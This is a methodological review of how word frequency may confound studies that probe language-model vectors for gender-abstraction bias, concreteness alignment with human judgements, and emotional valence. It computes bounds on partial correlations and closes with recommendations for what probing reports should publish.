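Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, report that language models associate abstract words with men and concrete words with women. They used human concreteness ratings for 39,953 words and 62,889 phrases, and 12 models, from word2vec and GloVe to recent models that produce vectors for whole texts. To score a term's gender association, they subtracted the female vector from the male vector in each of five pairs, such as *he* and *she*, averaged the results, and took the cosine similarity between the term's vector and this average. A positive score indicates an association with men.

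Frequency is an obvious possible confound here, because Valentini and colleagues had found that a similar gender score follows word frequency even in shuffled text. Guilbeault and Desikan therefore regressed the gender score on concreteness and log frequency from SUBTLEX-US. For phrases, they averaged the log frequencies of the words. The table gives the coefficient of concreteness, averaged over the 12 models. With no covariates, this coefficient equals the ordinary correlation.

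| Covariates | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | −.085 | −.252 |
| Frequency | −.091 | −.146 |
| Length | −.117 | −.181 |
| Part of speech | −.068 | −.196 |
| All | −.099 | −.106 |

The last row also controls for age of acquisition, number of senses, valence, arousal and dominance. For words, that row covers only about 13,000 terms. The coefficient for those terms was −.063 without any controls, so adding the full set of controls strengthened the association. For phrases, controlling for frequency alone removed 42% of the association.

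#### Single words

Among the single words, concreteness correlates with log frequency at .17, so a gender score that tracked only frequency could correlate with concreteness by up to .17 in either direction. The average correlation of −.085 is well within this limit, so the regression is needed to test whether frequency is responsible. Controlling for frequency made almost no difference on average. The association was also negative within every fifth of the frequency range, from −.127 among the rarest words to −.065 in the second most common fifth.

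However, the average conceals large shifts in individual models. Writing g for the gender score, c for concreteness and f for log frequency, the coefficient after controlling for frequency is

β = [r(g, c) − r(g, f) × r(f, c)] / (1 − r(f, c)²)

Guilbeault and Desikan give β and r(g, c) for each model, and r(f, c) is .17, so we can solve for r(g, f), the correlation between the gender score and frequency. The last column below shows the result. It is approximate, especially for word2vec and GloVe, which cover fewer of the words.

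| Model | No control | Controlling for frequency | Implied correlation of gender score with log frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −.113 | −.033 | −.48 |
| RoBERTa | −.026 | .019 | −.26 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | −.209 | −.219 | .02 |
| word2vec | −.115 | −.158 | .23 |
| GloVe | −.076 | −.137 | .34 |
| DistilBERT | −.042 | −.104 | .35 |
| Average of all 12 | −.085 | −.091 | .02 |

In BERT, rare words score as more male, and frequency accounts for about 70% of the association with concreteness. In GloVe, common words score as more male, as Valentini and colleagues also found, and frequency hides part of the association. These opposite tendencies cancel out in the average. Even BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, have strong frequency effects in opposite directions. The words and gender pairs were the same for both, so this difference probably comes from how the models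 construct their vectors rather than from how people use the words.

The claim about single words therefore still holds after controlling for frequency, but the effect is very small. A coefficient of −.091 corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in the gender score, and two of the 12 models had a positive coefficient after the control.

#### Phrases

The results for phrases depend on the type of model. Four of the 12 models are designed to produce a single vector for a whole text: MPNet, Nomic Embed, Qwen3 Embedding and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Their average coefficient shrank only from −.229 to −.193 after controlling for frequency. The average for the other eight shrank from −.264 to −.123, and the coefficient for ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of static vectors, shrank from −.189 to −.026.

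A likely reason is that several of the other eight models represent a phrase by averaging the vectors of its words or word pieces, at least when they have no vector for the phrase itself. Each word's frequency then directly affects the phrase's vector. The four text-embedding models provide better evidence for the claim about phrases. With every covariate included, their average was still −.162, compared with −.078 for the rest.

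Average word frequency is also a weak measure of how common a phrase is. *Hot* and *dog* are both common words, but their frequencies are a poor guide to how often people mention hot dogs. By the sensitivity analysis for noisy norms, frequency could explain the entire phrase result only if the measure's reliability were below about .42 to .49, assuming phrase concreteness correlates with average word frequency at .35 or less. Average word frequency would then have to correlate below roughly .65 to .70 with the frequency that actually affects the vectors. Its correlation with whole-phrase frequency could easily be lower than that.

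Guilbeault and Desikan explain part of the drop by saying that more abstract phrases consist of rarer words. This is a little surprising, since abstract phrases such as *in the long run* consist of very common ones. They have published the gender score of every term in every model, so anyone can check the direction and run a stronger test:

1. Count each whole phrase in an open training corpus, for example with the search tool of Liu and colleagues.
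2. Add the log of this count to the regression alongside average word frequency, with curved terms for both.
3. Repeat the analysis within fifths of phrase frequency, which Guilbeault and Desikan did only for single words.

#### Other languages and free associations

Frequency explains even less in the other languages Guilbeault and Desikan studied. Controlling for it changed the coefficient from −.268 to −.269 in Dutch and from −.111 to −.112 in Chinese, and left it at −.194 in Persian. The choice of gender pairs mattered far more. When they built the Dutch gender direction from pairs that included pronouns, the correlation became positive (.217), because *zij* means both "she" and "they" and *haar* means both "her" and "hair". Controlling for frequency would not have revealed this problem. They had left these pairs out of their main Dutch analysis because of the ambiguity, and tested them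 separately to show its effect.

They also examined free associations, in which people or language models name the first three words that a cue brings to mind. More abstract cues led to responses with more male gender scores, with average correlations of −.18 for people and between −.14 and −.22 for three language models. These correlations don't control for frequency. Concrete and abstract cues may elicit responses that differ in frequency, and in some models the gender score tracks frequency closely. The association data are public, so a researcher could control for the log frequency of the cue and the average log frequency of the responses.

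### Concreteness and human–model alignment

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, asked whether people and language models organise word meanings in similar ways, and whether concreteness explains the similarity. Forty German speakers saw nouns in groups of three and chose the one least like the others. The study's 40 nouns form 9,880 such groups. Two nouns counted as similar if people rarely chose either when both appeared in a group.

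Iaia and colleagues compared these judgements with the distances between the nouns' vectors in five German models, using representational similarity analysis. The correlations were .53 for word2vec, .51 for fastText, .37 and .24 for two sizes of BERT, and .14 for GPT-2. For BERT and GPT-2, they used the fixed input vectors, before the models process them in context.

They controlled for frequency mainly through their choice of words. They used eight concrete and eight abstract nouns of moderate frequency, eight common and eight rare nouns of moderate concreteness, and eight typical nouns from the same area of meaning. This weakens the usual link between concreteness and frequency while leaving enough variation in frequency to detect its effects. The matching was loose, because "moderate" meant within one standard deviation of the average. If the logarithms are base 10, as is usual for SUBTLEX,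 two matched words could differ in frequency by a factor of 35.

Partial correlations control for much of what the matching missed. With SUBTLEX-DE log frequency, word length and spelling similarity held constant, differences in concreteness correlated with the human judgements at .53. For the models, the partial correlations ranged from .06 in GPT-2, which was not significant, to .30 in fastText. None differed from the uncontrolled value by more than .01.

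Frequency could hardly have produced the alignment of .37 between people and models, although some of the vectors clearly encode it. Distances in the larger BERT correlated almost as strongly with differences in frequency (.19) as with differences in concreteness (.22). But the human judgements showed no significant correlation with frequency once concreteness was held constant, which implies a correlation below about .07 for 780 word pairs. Frequency's contribution to the alignment is the product of its correlations with the model distances and the human judgements, which is at most .19 × .07, or about .01. Pairs that share a word are not independent, so the true human correlation could be larger, but even a correlation of .20 would contribute only .04.

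The claim that concreteness *drives* the alignment is harder to support. Iaia and colleagues used regressions fitted on other words to remove each property from the vectors in turn, then measured the alignment again. Removing concreteness lowered it by 20.6% on average. Removing frequency had a significant effect only in the larger BERT, and the significant drops for frequency, length and spelling similarity were all below 7.6%. Concreteness therefore matters much more than these three, but about four fifths of the alignment remains without it.

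The comparison may also favour concreteness slightly. Iaia and colleagues removed concreteness using automatic ratings that other researchers had generated from word vectors, whereas the frequencies came from counting words in subtitles. A property computed from vectors is likely to be easier to find in vectors and remove. The automatic ratings correlated at .86 with the participants' own. Repeating the removal with human ratings for the training words would show whether the source of the ratings matters.

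The main limitation is the number of words. Iaia and colleagues note that their nouns cover a narrower range of frequency than ordinary text and include too many rare words. Resampling the words and adding a matrix of average frequencies, both described earlier, would be useful here.

### Valence in emotion vectors

Studies published in 2026 report much larger correlations for emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that the main axis of variation among Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors correlated with valence at .81 across 45 emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two models with public weights and found correlations of .83 in Gemma-4-E4B and .76 in Apertus-8B.

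They had each model write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions in Anthropic's study, then averaged the model's internal vectors over all the words in those nine stories. To remove features common to all stories, they found the main directions of variation among 40 neutral stories and subtracted them. They report no control for word frequency, and their account of Anthropic's method does not mention one. Subtracting the neutral directions may remove some frequency information, but only if the neutral stories differ in how common their words are.

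The vectors come from stories that models wrote under instructions never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. The rarity of the word *euphoric* therefore cannot affect its vector directly, as it could in a study of single words. But models may use rarer vocabulary in stories about emotions with rarer names, or in stories about unpleasant emotions. The frequency of the emotion word and the average frequency of the words in its stories are therefore separate possible confounds.

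Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, used only nine very short stories, one for each emotion. They had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times, averaged the resulting vectors for each emotion, and took the main direction of variation among the nine averages as their "V-axis". Their main model was Qwen3-4B. They report that the V-axis correlates at .703 with the valence ratings of Warriner and colleagues, separates positive from negative film reviews, and predicts brain activity in people watching emotional videos.

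#### What the controls for the V-axis test

None of the three specificity controls that Radwan and colleagues describe can rule out frequency.

In the first, they replaced the content words in the nine stories with invented ones. The resulting direction could no longer separate positive from negative reviews. This shows that the V-axis depends on the content words and not on sentence structure. But the replacement removed the words' frequency along with their meaning, so a direction based on frequency would also have failed.

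The second control compared the V-axis with random directions, whose correlations with word ratings were typically about .10. The V-axis clearly does better, but this doesn't rule out frequency, because a direction that tracks frequency could also outperform random ones. With thousands of words, .10 is more than sampling error alone would produce, so the random directions probably pick up some of the dominant variation in the vectors, which may include frequency.

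For the third, they used the same method to build an arousal axis, which correlated with arousal ratings at no more than .18. They take the contrast with valence as evidence that the method does not find just any emotional scale. However, frequency correlates with valence and hardly at all with arousal, so a frequency direction would show a similar but smaller contrast.

#### How much frequency could explain

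The size of the correlations is much stronger evidence than these controls. A probe that relies only on a linear effect of frequency cannot correlate with valence more strongly than frequency does. Radwan and colleagues tested the V-axis on the norms of Warriner and colleagues, in which frequency and valence correlate at .182. The V-axis's correlation with valence was almost four times as high.

We can also calculate the lowest partial correlation that is compatible with a published result, even without knowing how the probe's output correlates with frequency. A regression on frequency and the output together cannot explain less than the output explains alone, so the earlier formula for the squared partial correlation gives

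r(p, y | f)² ≥ [r(p, y)² − r(f, y)²] / [1 − r(f, y)²]

where p is the output, y the rating and f log frequency. The table applies this to the emotion studies, and to the valence direction that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 3.1-8B. The last two columns assume that valence correlates with frequency at .18, as it does in the norms of Warriner and colleagues, or at .40, the highest value reported for any of the word sets discussed earlier.

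| Model or axis | Number of words | Reported correlation | Lowest partial correlation if frequency and valence correlate at .18 | The same at .40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | .83 | .82 | .79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | .81 | .80 | .77 |
| Apertus-8B | 171 | .76 | .75 | .71 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44,728 | .71 | .70 | .64 |
| V-axis | about 14,000 in the full norms | .703 | .69 | .63 |

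Even in the worst case, most of each correlation remains. A linear effect of frequency cannot be the main explanation for any of them unless valence and frequency are far more closely related in the study's own words than in any published word set.

Small sets of words need more caution because their correlation can differ from that of the wider vocabulary. If the 45 emotion words rated for the Claude study were a random sample from a vocabulary with a correlation of .18, their correlation could plausibly lie between −.12 and .45. At .45, the partial correlation for Claude would still be at least .75. For 171 words, the range is .03 to .32. Emotion words are not a random sample, so these ranges are only a guide.

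The problem is worse in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026), which compared the arrangement of 17 emotions in two models with human ratings of valence and arousal. It found significant agreement in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The significance test shuffled the emotion labels, which also breaks any link with word frequency, so a significant result doesn't rule out frequency as the explanation. With only 17 words, a correlation between valence and frequency would have to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so a substantial confound could go unnoticed.

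How often an emotion occurs in the data could also affect the paper's results. The paper measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier could tell apart comments expressing them, using equal numbers of comments for both. But a pair of rare emotions still had far fewer comments than a pair of common ones. A classifier with less training data usually does worse, which would make rare emotions look more alike. The paper reports that its main findings also held with cosine distance, which doesn't use a classifier, so the difference in training data is probably not the main explanation for them.

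Word frequency can more easily explain weak correlations than strong ones. van der Ben and colleagues found that the second axis of variation correlated with arousal at up to .45 on stories written by Gemma-4-E4B, but at no more than .21 on stories written by Apertus-8B. In a set of 171 words, arousal and frequency could correlate at .15 by chance, which could account for much of the weaker result. The published peaks are also the highest values from 31 or 40 layers, and selecting the highest makes small correlations look larger. Even the strong valence results vary sharply between layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation was .83 at layer 16 and .14 at layer 17.

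#### Computations that would settle it

van der Ben and colleagues have published their code and stories, so a researcher could replace these limits with exact values:

1. Look up the log frequency of all 171 emotion words and correlate it with their valence ratings.
2. For each emotion, calculate the average log frequency of the words in its stories, and the average story length.
3. Calculate the partial correlation between the main axis and valence, controlling for all three.
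4. Resample the emotions to get a confidence interval.

The first step takes a few minutes and needs no language model. The analysis should include story length because it varied widely, from 65 to 665 words in the Apertus set.

Radwan and colleagues have not released their code, but they print the nine stories and the paraphrasing instruction, and the weights of Qwen3-4B are public. Anyone could rebuild the V-axis, place the words from the norms along it and calculate the partial correlation directly. The result for film reviews needs a different baseline, because the limit of .182 applies to ratings of single words. A suitable baseline would classify reviews as positive or negative using only the average log frequency of their words. Frequency is a less plausible explanation for the brain result, because the participants watched videos rather than reading.

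None of these calculations would show that the models *use* valence. The evidence for that comes from experiments in which Sofroniew and colleagues changed Claude's preferences by adding emotion vectors to its internal states. To check whether word frequency contributed to this effect, researchers would have to remove any frequency component from the vectors and repeat the experiments, which only Anthropic can do with Claude. Van der Ben and colleagues leave such interventions on the two open models to future work, so a new study could include the frequency control from the start.

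### What a probing report should state

Most of the uncertainty above comes from numbers that the researchers could have calculated easily but did not publish. A report on a probe for a rated feature should give:

- the full list of words, with the reasons for leaving any out, and the layer, context and averaging method behind each vector
- the source and scale of the frequency counts, and how the researchers handled phrases and words with a count of zero
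- the correlation between the rated feature and log frequency in the study's own words, with a plot or group averages that would reveal a curve
- the held-out score of a frequency-only baseline, and the gain from adding the vectors
- the correlation between the probe's output and log frequency, and the partial correlation with the ratings, with a confidence interval from resampling words
- results for each model and layer as well as the average, since opposite frequency effects can cancel out
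- the uncontrolled result on the same words whenever a covariate is missing for some of them
- a file with each word's rating, covariates and predicted value, so that others can try a different control
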